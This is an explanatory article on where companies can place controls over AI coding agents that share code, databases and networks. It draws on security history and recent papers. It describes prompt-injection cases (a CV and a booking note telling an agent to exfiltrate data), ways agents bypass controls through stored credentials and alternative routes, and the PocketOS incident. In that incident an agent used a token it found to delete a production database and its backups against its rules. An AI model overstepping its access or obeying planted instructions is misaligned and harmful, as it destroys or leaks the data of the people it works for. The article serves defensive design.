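# Choosing where to enforce controls when many AI agents share the same systems

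## Agents, shared systems and enforcement points

An enforcement point is a place in a computer system where a control can inspect an action and stop it before it takes effect. Examples include the login check on a database and the approval a company requires before new code is added to its product. Choosing where to put enforcement points is an old problem in computer security that companies face again with AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with little or no step-by-step human approval. Companies can now run agents from several suppliers, and those agents work on the same code, data and machines as staff and older kinds of automation.

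A hypothetical company sells booking software and keeps its code on GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code. One morning, a developer assigns one bug report to GitHub's own agent, Copilot, and another to Anthropic's Claude. Each agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the shared code. A second developer runs OpenAI's Codex on a laptop connected to the customer database to find out why some bookings appear twice. Codex writes a repair script and uses it to delete the duplicates. An update bot, which has no language model in it, opens a pull request that moves the company to a newer release of a software library. In the afternoon, a database engineer manually restores a few bookings that the script wrongly deleted. By evening, the developers have merged all three pull requests.

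Products that let several agents work in the same system are already on sale. In February, GitHub (2026) made Claude and Codex available to its business customers, and a developer can assign one task to either of them, to Copilot, or to several agents at once to compare their approaches. GitHub says agents are already among the top contributors by number of pull requests in many organisations.

Agents act through tools. A tool is a function, such as a database query or an operating-system command, that an agent can call to read or change something outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call works. The model receives a list of tool definitions and produces a structured call, the surrounding software executes it, and the result returns to the model and may shape its next step. The Model Context Protocol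 (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Once someone wraps a database or an online service in an MCP server, any agent that follows the protocol can discover and call its tools. The paper cites one count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Many tools also need a credential, which is a password, key or token that a program presents to show who it is or what it may use. Traffic that leaves the company's machines for outside addresses is called egress.

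Suppose the company now adopts a rule that nobody may delete customer records without a second person's approval, and an administrator enters it in Copilot's settings. The rule doesn't affect Codex on the laptop, the update bot or the engineer, because none of them runs the software that applies the setting. GitHub says its Copilot policies can apply only where users sign in to Copilot, and that its policy on MCP servers does not control how other companies' applications, such as Cursor, Windsurf or Claude, use GitHub's own MCP server. There are gaps within a single product too. GitHub warns that even if an administrator switches off the policy "Copilot can search the web", the Copilot agent running in its cloud can still reach the internet. But when Claude and Codex run as coding agents within GitHub, they come under the same protections as Copilot's cloud agent. Which controls apply to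 an agent therefore depends more on where it runs and which systems it can reach from there than on which vendor made it.

### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out the general form of a shared control in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer, but the defences of the time mostly kept outsiders out. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, instead assumed that the attacker had a legitimate account and could write and run programs on the machine, which is roughly the position of a misdirected coding agent.

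The panel recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind that program may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

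- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the mechanism can switch off the protection.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus itself, and has to meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed on all of them. Its hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

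It is hard to ensure that the system always invokes the monitor when agents are controlled at the level of tools. *Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling agents at the boundary of the host machine, notes that a monitor placed where software dispatches tool calls observes only the actions an agent declares. If the declared action is "run this script", the monitor records one command, whatever the script goes on to delete or send. *Kairos* instead isolates the agent and checks every event that crosses the boundary, so coverage no longer depends on which interface the agent uses.

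Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) drew eight design principles from the lessons of the period. Complete mediation, the principle closest to the reference monitor, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The paper drew three consequences from this rule that designers still overlook. The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also makes stored results of earlier checks suspect, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

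Least privilege, another of the eight, means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards. The principle is harder to apply to agents because an agent works out its steps as it goes, whereas a payroll program does the same few things each month. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

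Saltzer and Schroeder also gave a reason for caution about large shared controls. Their principle of least common mechanism advises designers to minimise any machinery on which all users depend, since a fault in it harms everyone and every user has to be satisfied that it is sound. A single control in front of all agents, staff and bots is machinery of this kind. The principle therefore conflicts here with complete mediation, which favours one point that everything passes through. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

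### Zero trust and the path of one request

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about programs inside one computer. A modern company spreads its resources over offices, laptops and rented cloud services, and for years many companies treated anything already inside their network as safe. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the NIST publication numbered SP 800-207, set out the alternative. Zero trust is a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request, on the assumption that an attacker is already in the network. Its seven tenets, in brief, are these:

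1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource.
2. Secure all communication, and grant no trust on the strength of network location.
3. Grant access to each resource session by session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. Decide by a dynamic policy that considers the identity of the client, the application and the state of the device, and may also consider behaviour and circumstances.
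5. Monitor the integrity and security of all devices and systems that the organisation owns or connects with.
6. Authenticate and authorise strictly before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating afterwards.
7. Collect information about assets, networks and communications, and use it to improve security.

The architecture separates deciding from enforcing. A policy decision point evaluates the rules. Its two parts are a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by opening or closing the path to the resource. A policy enforcement point on that path enables, monitors and ends the connection.

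Codex's attempt to delete the duplicate bookings shows how the parts work together. Suppose the company's enforcement point is a gateway in front of the database. The gateway holds the delete command and tells the decision point which agent sent it, for which developer, from which laptop, and which operation it requests on which table. The policy engine checks these details against the company's rules and other information, such as whether the laptop has its security updates. The rules require a second person to approve any deletion of customer records, and nobody has done so. The engine logs a denial, the administrator signals the gateway to refuse the command, and the bookings stay in place. If a colleague had approved the deletion, the administrator would have generated a credential for the session and configured the gateway to let the command through.

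The same decision point could also serve gateways in front of other systems, so the company would only need to write its rule once. But the decision point can only evaluate what an enforcement point forwards to it. If the database password is also saved in a file on the laptop, a script can use it to log in to the database directly, and the gateway never receives the command.

An enforcement point's position also limits what it can do. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted and the checkpoint has no further effect. They advise moving enforcement close to the resource to keep this trusted area small, which is also the core of the zero-trust case against relying on a network's outer edge. They note that older policies were applied at large "choke points" that gave the most effect for the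 effort. Strictly, a chokepoint is an enforcement point that every route to a given effect must cross, so the gateway is one only if the database refuses all other connections.

SP 800-207 is ambiguous about how often access decisions should be made, which matters more for agents than it did for people. It defines zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but its third tenet grants access per session and allows the requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". An agent may make many tool calls in one session, and something it reads halfway through can change what it does next, so a check at the start of the session is weak evidence about the later calls.

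### Why a valid credential does not prove a legitimate request

An enforcement point can check every request and still allow a harmful one, because the program making the request may have more authority than whoever prompted it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which involved a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. A user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and allowed the request, and the billing information was lost.

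All the checks were in place, but the compiler was a deputy acting partly for the user and partly for the company, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user could then give the compiler only rights that the user already held.

Language models make the confusion much harder to remove. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, and the model treats them as if they came from its user. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. He contrasted this with SQL injection,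 an older attack in which a database executes an attacker's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such division and only predicts the next piece of text, so he called it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubted that prompt injection will ever be fully prevented.

At the booking company, customers can type anything into the notes field of a booking. Suppose a note contains an instruction to send the customer table to an outside address, and Codex reads the note and complies. The database receives a valid credential, from a known laptop, for a table that the developer is entitled to read. Authentication, which establishes who is asking, succeeds, but authorisation, which decides whether this particular act is allowed, should fail because nobody at the company asked for the table to be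 sent out. Surapani and colleagues attribute the problem to a separation of roles. The person who requested the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be different, and a check on the credential alone examines only one of them.

David C concludes that designers should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He recommends a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule would stop the theft through the notes field, but it would also stop Codex from repairing bookings as it reads them, which is what the developer built it to do. More generally, according to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only allow or refuse, and can only approximate where an instruction came from, must err towards either blocking legitimate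 work or letting attacks through.

### Coverage, bypass risk and accountability

Three tests help compare places to enforce a control. The first is coverage, the share of routes to an effect that pass through the enforcement point. A route is one path by which an actor can cause the effect. The setting in Copilot covers only Copilot's routes to deleting a booking, while the database gateway also covers those of Codex and the engineer, provided they connect through it. Calculating coverage requires a list of the routes, so an assessment has to start by making one.

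A monitor with high coverage can still make wrong decisions. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor that checks each tool call before execution, using a core whose functions have mathematical proofs, and states that such a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. The proofs also don't guarantee that the information the monitor relies on is correct. If an attacker has altered a company directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve the wrong address.

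Bypass risk is the chance that an action takes effect without being checked at the enforcement point meant to check it. Two methods of restricting agents to approved MCP servers show how bypass risk differs from coverage. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes a registry that recognises servers by name or identifier, which users can bypass by editing configuration files. It recommends a settings file that users cannot override and that can also match a server's address or the command that starts it. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), this newer method also fails closed, meaning that it blocks a server when the policy is malformed or unverifiable. As of August 2026, however, it worked only in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and the code editor VS Code. The newer method is harder to bypass where it applies, but it does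 not cover Codex on the laptop.

Accountability is the ability to tie an action to the agent that took it, the person or organisation it acted for, and the rule that allowed it. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and therefore as the "unit of accountability". If Codex logs in to the database with the developer's password, the two are one principal, and the log doesn't show which of them deleted a record. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and recommend that a person be able to trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three from end to end.

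## Listing the routes to each harmful effect

The booking company will probably find more routes if it starts from the harmful effects rather than from the agents. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts with each lasting effect, identifies the system where it finally happens, such as the database that stores a record, and traces back to every entry point where someone can request it. A team that starts from the agents will list the tools it gave them, but may overlook routes such as a password in a file or an engineer at a console.

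The first step is to name each harmful effect as an outcome. "An unapproved change reaches the code that customers run" covers a tampered software library that a build machine downloads, whereas "someone merges a bad pull request" leaves it out. Zheng and Yang (2026) make a similar point about tools in *CONTINUITY*. An agent may send the same data out by email, web request, browser, shell command or another agent, so a control has to cover the whole class of effect rather than one tool name. Equivalent tools may also pass through different checks, so *Metis* (2026), a design for controlling software agents as they run, calls for a gate to report which paths to an effect it covers.

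The next step is to list the actors and the interfaces they use. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) counts the model, the code that drives it and every process that either of them starts as part of the agent, so the repair script that Codex wrote counts as part of Codex. Zhu and Wang distinguish five interfaces: graphical screens, the command line, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one program calls another), scripts and MCP servers. The list should also include people, bots and stored credentials. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a specification for approving high-risk actions, requires a deployment to identify every component that can produce the protected effect. Its examples of ways around a control include an administrative interface, an alternative tool and a credential that the agent holds separately.

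The company can then trace each route from actor to effect. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for governing agents while they run, lists several that are easy to overlook: retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's software library, processes started from a shell, and background workers. One effect can also be a route to another. For example, a developer or agent can alter production data without logging in to the database by getting a migration merged, which is a script that changes the database when the company installs a new version of its software.

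The last step is to mark the enforcement points on each route. A point counts only if every request on that route must cross it and it can stop the request, so monitoring alone doesn't qualify. *ZeroGate* describes shadow deployments, in which a monitor records what it would have decided while the action goes ahead. The paper says operators should label these monitors clearly and leave uncovered routes out of any claim about coverage.

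### Twelve routes in one company

The booking company has four places where it could put controls. The agent runtime (R) is the software on a company machine that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls. The tool gateway (T) is a proxy between agents and tools that checks and records each call. The merge gate (M) is the set of checks and approvals a code change must pass before it joins the shared branch, and the network edge (N) is where the company's traffic leaves for outside addresses. An invented inventory for three effects might look like this:

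| Effect | Route | R | T | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Pull request from an agent on a company machine | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Code changes | Pull request from a human or a vendor-hosted agent | | | ✓ | |
| Code changes | Administrator's direct push to the shared branch | | | | |
| Code changes | Altered package pulled into a build | | | | ✓ |
| Production data | Agent's call through the gateway | ✓ | ✓ | | |
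| Production data | Agent's shell using a stored credential | ✓ | | | |
| Production data | Human at the database console | | | | |
| Production data | Migration in merged code | | | ✓ | |
| Data leaving | Agent's call to an outside service | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Data leaving | Agent's web request | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Data leaving | Vendor-hosted agent that reads through the gateway | | ✓ | | |
| Data leaving | Human upload | | | | ✓ |
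| Routes covered | Out of 12 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Together the four places cover 10 of the 12 routes. The exceptions are the administrator's direct push and an engineer's use of the database console. The gateway in this example handles only agents' tool calls, so the engineer's console session doesn't pass through it.

Vendor-hosted agents create some of the less obvious gaps. They run on the vendor's machines, outside the company's network, where its runtime settings don't apply. If such an agent reads customer records through the gateway, the data has left the company by the time the agent receives it, so the company can block the read only at the gateway.

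The ticks under R are valid only if the company has set the control in every agent that it runs. If it has configured Copilot and Claude but forgotten Codex, each agent route splits into a controlled version and an uncontrolled one. R then cannot count as covering the routes these agents share. The shell with a stored credential has no other enforcement point, so the total falls from 10 to 9. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the stop and approval controls in agent frameworks, describes the same weakness at a smaller scale. When a framework relies on wrappers (checking code placed around each tool), a tool that a programmer forgot to wrap runs unchecked, without any warning.

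### When a set of points is sufficient

Routes share stages, so a graph represents them better than a list. Every entry, program, gateway and data store is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a request can pass that way. A route is a path along the arrows from an entry to an effect.

A set of enforcement points *C* is a cut for an effect if every path from an entry to that effect contains at least one member of *C*. A chokepoint is a cut with a single member. To test whether *C* is a cut, we can delete its members from the graph and look for any remaining path from an entry to the effect. Each such path is an uncovered route.

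For data leaving the booking company, the gateway and the network edge together form a cut. The network edge is on three of the four routes, and it is the only control point that a human upload crosses. The fourth route, the vendor-hosted agent, crosses only the gateway, so both are needed. Controls in the runtime may be worth adding as a further check on two of the routes, but the cut doesn't depend on them.

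Even together, controls at the four places would not block every route to code changes or production data, because the direct push and the database console bypass all four. The company could close both routes by changing who may push and who may log in directly, but buying a stricter gateway would not affect them.

Software can propose cuts automatically when it has the whole graph. King, Jha and colleagues (2010), in *Automating Security Mediation Placement*, did this for individual Java programs. They built a graph in which any set of nodes that cuts it corresponds to a set of places where added security checks would satisfy the program's policy, then searched for the smallest such sets. Their tool handled programs of 20,000 lines in under 100 seconds, and its suggestions resembled those of expert programmers 80 per cent of the time. A web application spread over several virtual machines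 is closer to the booking company's situation. Muthukumaran, one of King's co-authors, applied a graph cut to one and found that 27 additional checks at program entry points were enough against remote attackers. Both results depended on code or access policies that a program could read. A company has no such complete description of its agents, staff habits and vendor services, so people have to draw much of the graph by hand.

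A cut also guarantees only that each request is checked. The altered package has to pass through the network edge because the build machine downloads it, but a rule about addresses will let it in if it comes from an address the company allows.

### What a coverage figure hides

Controls cover 10 of the 12 routes, or 83 per cent, but this figure makes the company sound safer than it is because both uncovered routes belong to people with very wide permissions. An administrator can replace any file in the product with a direct push, and someone at the console can drop the whole customer table with one command.

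The percentage also depends on how finely someone divides the routes. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel, its privileged core, checks what agents do. An earlier version of the paper claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". Son withdrew that claim after a recount found 59 paths, 43 of them with checks. Of the other 16, ten need no check because they only read harmless descriptive data or touch no protected resource. The remaining six reach real resources, including operations that store data and send messages.

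The checked paths make up 73 per cent of all paths, or 88 per cent if the ten harmless ones are excluded. Twenty of the checked paths are individual tools that share one entrance to the gateway, and counting them as a single path lowers the second figure to about 80 per cent. The same six paths are unchecked however the coverage is calculated. A coverage figure should therefore appear with a list of the unchecked paths, and two controls can be compared fairly only if both use the same inventory.

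Weighting the routes by harm corrects part of the problem. The company gives each route a weight *w* for the worst damage someone could do through it, and calculates:

weighted coverage = (sum of *w* over routes with an enforcement point) ÷ (sum of *w* over all routes)

If the direct push and the database console each get a weight of 5 and the other ten routes a weight of 1, the total weight is 20 and the covered weight is 10, so coverage drops from 83 to 50 per cent. These weights are invented, and real ones would also be rough judgements. Real weights should reflect how much a single use of the route can change, whether the company can undo the change, and how soon anyone would notice. Setting them before comparing controls is better, because a team that already prefers a product can easily choose weights that favour it.

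For accidents, the company should multiply the harm on each route by how often it expects things to go wrong there, because agents and people make mistakes mostly on the routes they use every day. An attacker who has planted instructions in a booking note will instead try to steer the agent towards whichever route is open, so for that threat the most damaging uncovered route is more informative than any average. Agents may also find open routes without an attacker's help. Zhu and Wang cite a benchmark, HarnessSecurity-Bench, that recorded alternative paths through permitted tools after a command was restricted.

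Counting the routes each control covers can also mislead about which control to keep. The runtime covers five routes, the most in the table, but it is the only enforcement point on one of them, the shell with a stored credential. The merge gate covers three routes and is the only enforcement point on two: pull requests from humans or vendor-hosted agents, and migrations.

### Gaps that researchers found in the Linux kernel

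Operating-system researchers had to solve this problem in the early 2000s, with far more routes. The Linux Security Modules framework added hooks to the Linux kernel. A hook is a call that lets a security module allow or block an operation, such as reading a file. Developers placed the hooks by hand, deep in the code near the operations they guard, and nobody could be sure that every path to an operation went through a hook.

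Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, checked the paths without running the kernel. They labelled each reference to a file or other protected object "unchecked" where a function first declares it. Passing a hook changed the label to "checked", and any function that performs a sensitive operation would accept only "checked" objects. CQUAL, an existing program-analysis tool, then reported each chain of function calls along which an unchecked object could reach such an operation. Each reported chain is a path that avoids every hook, so this is another form of the deletion test.

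The analysis of four parts of the kernel produced 524 reports. Most were false alarms. Many involved functions that only initialise an object or count how many programs are using it, and once the researchers excluded these the reports fell by about three quarters. Among the rest they confirmed one gap that an attacker could exploit, in the code for locking files:

1. A program asks to lock a file of its own, which it identifies by a number.
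2. The kernel looks up the number, and the hook approves the file it finds.
3. The kernel passes on the number rather than the file, and a later function looks it up a second time.
4. Between the two lookups, another part of the attacker's program makes the number refer to a different file, which the kernel then locks although the hook never examined it.

The request passed through an enforcement point, so a diagram would have shown its route as covered. But the operation acted on a different object from the one checked. Later kernel releases included a fix.

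Some other gaps came from work the kernel starts itself. When a program crashes, the kernel can save a copy of its memory to a file. A hook checked the creation of that file but not the writes that followed, whereas each write by an ordinary program would have been checked. A company's scheduled jobs and background workers are worth checking for similar gaps, because designers tend to put checks where users make requests. One gap was deliberate. After a program had mapped a file into its memory, it could keep reading the file even if the file's permissions changed. The framework's developers replied that checks on every read were optional, and they documented the exception. An inventory should also be able to record routes like this, which the owner knows are open and has accepted.

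The same three researchers had also built tools that observe a running kernel, which they described in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002). The tools were easy to run and found some misplaced hooks, but only on paths that the test programs used. Zhang and colleagues thought the tools would probably have missed the file-locking gap, since a well-behaved program doesn't swap files halfway through a request. Reading the code covers more paths but raises many more false alarms.

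Three years later Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2005), in *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework*, tried to derive hook placement from the operations being authorised. Their tool, TAHOE, works out which operations each hook authorises and which operations each kernel function performs, then matches the two. Removing a directory, for example, involves searching the parent directory, writing to it and deleting the entry. One hook authorises the search and the deletion and another authorises the write, so the function needs both. Finding the smallest set of hooks for a function is an instance of set cover, which is hard in general, so TAHOE used a simple approximation. A company with four candidate places for controls has only 16 combinations and can try them all.

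Ganapathy and colleagues compared TAHOE's output with the hand-made hook placement for SELinux, a widely used security module. Earlier studies had already helped to correct that placement. Across the 40 locations examined for file operations, TAHOE left out four necessary hooks and added an unnecessary one at 13 locations. Across the 12 locations for network sockets, it missed none and added four unnecessary ones. Missing hooks are the more serious error because they leave security holes, while unnecessary ones may block legitimate work.

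All four omissions arose because the descriptions of operations were incomplete. In one case, the researchers had not written the code patterns TAHOE needed to recognise certain reads and writes. In the other three, the hook updated a record inside the security module, and nobody had listed that update as an operation. TAHOE therefore still depended on manual work. People no longer had to list the places for hooks, but they did have to supply a list of 504 operations and write about 100 patterns for recognising them. Similarly, with agents, if nobody at the booking company lists "grants an outside account access to a folder" as a way for data to leave, graph analysis will not put a control on it.

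### A route inventory for agents

Zhu and Wang apply these ideas to agents that can reach one application through several interfaces. Their reference inventory has 12 families of effect, such as deleting a document, sending a message or granting access. Each family has one route through each of the five interfaces, for a total of 60.

Every route passes through six nodes, from the entry where the request arrives to the point where the change becomes permanent. All 60 routes share one node, the enforcement point, and each has five of its own, so the graph has 301 nodes and 300 arrows. A program confirms that each entry can reach its effect, then removes the shared node and confirms that no entry still can. The company would have to repeat this whenever it adds or changes a command, an API address, a script or an MCP tool, and approvals issued under the old inventory lapse.

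A cut ensures that the system checks each request against the policy, but agents can change route after receiving permission. Zhu and Wang handle this with tickets. The system first translates the request into a standard description of its effect, including who is acting, on what, for which recipient and for what purpose. If the policy allows the effect, the system issues a ticket that also names the exact route and records the current state of the target. Just before the change takes place, the system translates the request again and compares the effect, the route and the target's state with the ticket.

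If the agent obtained the ticket through a graphical screen and presents it on the command line, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to apply again. The policy will usually give the same answer for the same effect, but two interfaces can fill in missing details differently. A sharing command might include subfolders that the equivalent screen leaves out. Comparing the target's state also addresses a risk similar to the one in the Linux file lock, where the object changed between the check and the operation.

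Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two simulated systems, and the full design gave the intended result in all of them. They calculated that a guard on the graphical interface alone would have handled 576 scenarios correctly (33 per cent), and that one shared policy for all five interfaces would have handled 1,440 (83 per cent). The shared policy's 292 failures were 96 changes of route, 96 changes in the target between approval and execution, and 100 cases in which an agent read confidential material through one interface and sent it out through another. Each step in those 100 cases was permissible by itself, so a rule could detect the disclosure only if it took the earlier reading into account.

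Those percentages are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules for judging them. They do show which kinds of failure remain when a single policy applies to every route, and which mechanism deals with each.

In a second set of tests, Zhu and Wang planted one error at a time to see whether the checking programs would notice. They made 24 faulty versions of the inventory and its graph, for instance by deleting a route, connecting one to the wrong data system or drawing a path around the enforcement point. They also made 720 faulty requests, 12 for each route, by leaving out a required detail or changing the identity of the command or the type of action. The programs rejected every one. The implementation is private, so other researchers cannot yet repeat the tests or try errors of their own.

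The proofs assume that the inventory matches the deployed system exactly. Zhu and Wang state that the guarantee does not cover a route missing from both the inventory and the review of the deployment. The program could detect the deleted routes in their tests because it required every effect to have an entry for all five interfaces. That requirement would not reveal a forgotten maintenance script.

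The assumption is especially hard to meet for coding agents. Zhu and Wang's method doesn't assign meanings to arbitrary shell programs, so they recommend either restricting shell and script access to a fixed set of defined operations or leaving it out of the inventory. Codex needs a fairly free shell, so the row "agent's shell using a stored credential" covers an open-ended number of programs. The company can describe where those programs run and what they can reach, but not everything they might do. Zhu and Wang suggest combining a map of the routes with the data systems' own records of changes as evidence that the list is complete. A recorded change that matches no listed route points to one the company missed, provided that someone looks for it in the running system.

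## Controls inside each agent

The booking company cannot list everything Codex might do in a shell, and the agent runtime is the only place in its inventory that can check shell commands. Four kinds of control are possible there: written instructions to the model, the vendor's permission settings, hooks that run before a tool call, and a sandbox that the operating system enforces. They differ mainly in how much they depend on the model following them.

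| Control | Who can change it | What it sees | Can the model's choices defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Anyone who can edit the file or prompt, including an agent with write access | Nothing; the model reads them with the rest of its input | Yes, by misreading or disregarding them |
| Permission settings | The developer, unless an administrator locks them | The name and text of each tool call | Yes, by choosing an equivalent action that no rule names |
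| Hooks | Whoever controls the configuration and the script | The tool call, plus anything the script looks up | Yes, if the declared call doesn't reveal the effect |
| Sandbox | The developer, unless an administrator locks it | File and network access by the processes inside it | Not by wording, but the model can misuse whatever the sandbox permits |

Instructions for an agent often sit in a file, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Whether the model follows them depends partly on everything else it reads, including any text an attacker has planted in a booking note.

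Permission settings are rules that the agent's own program applies before it runs a tool call. They apply even if the model disregards them, but many match only the text of the call. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* gives the example of a rule against curl, a program that transfers data over networks, which matches the command as Claude writes it but misses other ways of starting curl. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for network limits that should hold however the command is written.

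A hook in a coding agent is a script that runs at a fixed point, such as before each shell command, and can block the action that follows. The company writes the script, so a hook can check conditions that a vendor's rule cannot, such as whether a second person has approved a deletion. eesel AI's *Claude Code admin controls*, a commercial guide, notes that a hook's approval doesn't override a matching rule that denies the call or requires a person's consent, so in Claude Code a hook can tighten those rules but not loosen them. Like any check on tool calls, a hook receives only the declared call, so it would have to read and analyze Codex's repair script to determine what the script deletes.

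A sandbox can restrict what a script does without interpreting its code. OpenAI says Codex's approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, while its sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The sandbox's limits also apply to programs that the agent starts. But they don't take an action's purpose into account, so a sandbox that lets Codex connect to the customer database allows deletions as well as queries.

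Sandboxes also vary by operating system. In Copilot's command-line program, the sandbox on macOS and Linux stops programs from bypassing the network rules by connecting directly, while on Windows it relies on programs to respect the proxy settings, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*. On Windows, Codex's rules against reading certain files apply to its own file tools but not to the processes it starts in a shell, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

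### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single call from the agent to Railway, the database's host, deleted the data and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. It wrote, "I violated every principle I was given: I guessed instead of verifying," according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*.

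A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but how the deletion happened is clearer. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab reported that the agent had found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume. Railway's interface accepted the call, as it would have from a person at the command line or an automated pipeline. The written rules were instructions to the model, and the only check that could have refused the call was on the token, which was valid.

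*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, recorded a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway also changed its interface so that deletions made through it can be undone for 48 hours. Railway's dashboard already had that delay.

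Enforced controls inside the agent could have stopped the deletion at several points. A sandbox that blocked access to the file containing the token would have kept the agent from using the token. A list of permitted network addresses would have stopped the call, unless PocketOS had listed Railway for its ordinary deployments. A rule requiring approval for network commands would have given a person the chance to refuse. None of these controls depends on the model following its instructions, but the last depends on a person reading the request carefully.

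### What the agent's own software can see

The runtime has more information about the task than any system that the agent's commands pass through later. For example, the records that GitHub lets administrators collect from Copilot include the user's prompts, the model's responses and some of its reasoning, and the arguments and results of each tool call. A database gateway receives a delete command and some details about the sender, but only the runtime also has the developer's request and the booking note that the agent read just before issuing the command.

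Fixed permission rules make little use of this context. Codex also has an automatic reviewer, which can decide on approval requests in place of the user. Administrators can require it and give it a policy written in ordinary prose. One of OpenAI's example policies names trusted internal destinations and tells the reviewer to deny actions that would expose credentials to untrusted ones. OpenAI turns the reviewer on for its own staff, and *Running Codex safely* says this lets routine work continue while stopping riskier actions. The reviewer can misjudge a request, so OpenAI also requires the sandbox and restricts the addresses Codex can reach.

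A control in the runtime also gives the earliest warning. It can stop a command before there is anything to restore or any other system has received a credential. It can also help the agent correct itself. An administrator who forbids a command in Codex can attach a reason, and OpenAI's example forbids the general delete command and recommends a narrower one that cleans up a code folder. With this advice, the agent can continue the task more safely. A bare error from a remote server gives the agent less information, and it may look for another route.

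### What administrators can enforce in three coding agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub let an administrator set central rules that developers cannot override in their own configuration. The details below come from the November 2026 documentation for Claude Code and Copilot and the June 2026 documentation for Codex.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Deny, ask and allow rules; can ignore developers' own rules | Rules that forbid a command or require approval | Deny, ask and allow rules; once any managed rule exists, unmatched actions need approval |
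| Working without approvals | Can turn this mode off | Can rule out the "never ask" policy | Can turn this mode off |
| Sandbox | Can require it and lock its list of network domains | Can limit it to read-only or to writing in the workspace | Can require it and block all work if it is unavailable |
| MCP servers | Lists of allowed and denied servers | List of approved servers, matched by name and identity | Lists of allowed and denied servers, but built-in ones are exempt from denial |
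| Hooks | Can supply hooks and control which ones run | Can require its own hooks and skip all others | No managed setting for hooks |
| Missing or faulty policy | Starts without a missing file; refuses to start if the file is malformed | Continues without the cloud policy if it has no valid copy and cannot fetch one | Can require a fresh policy at start-up and restrict work until it arrives |

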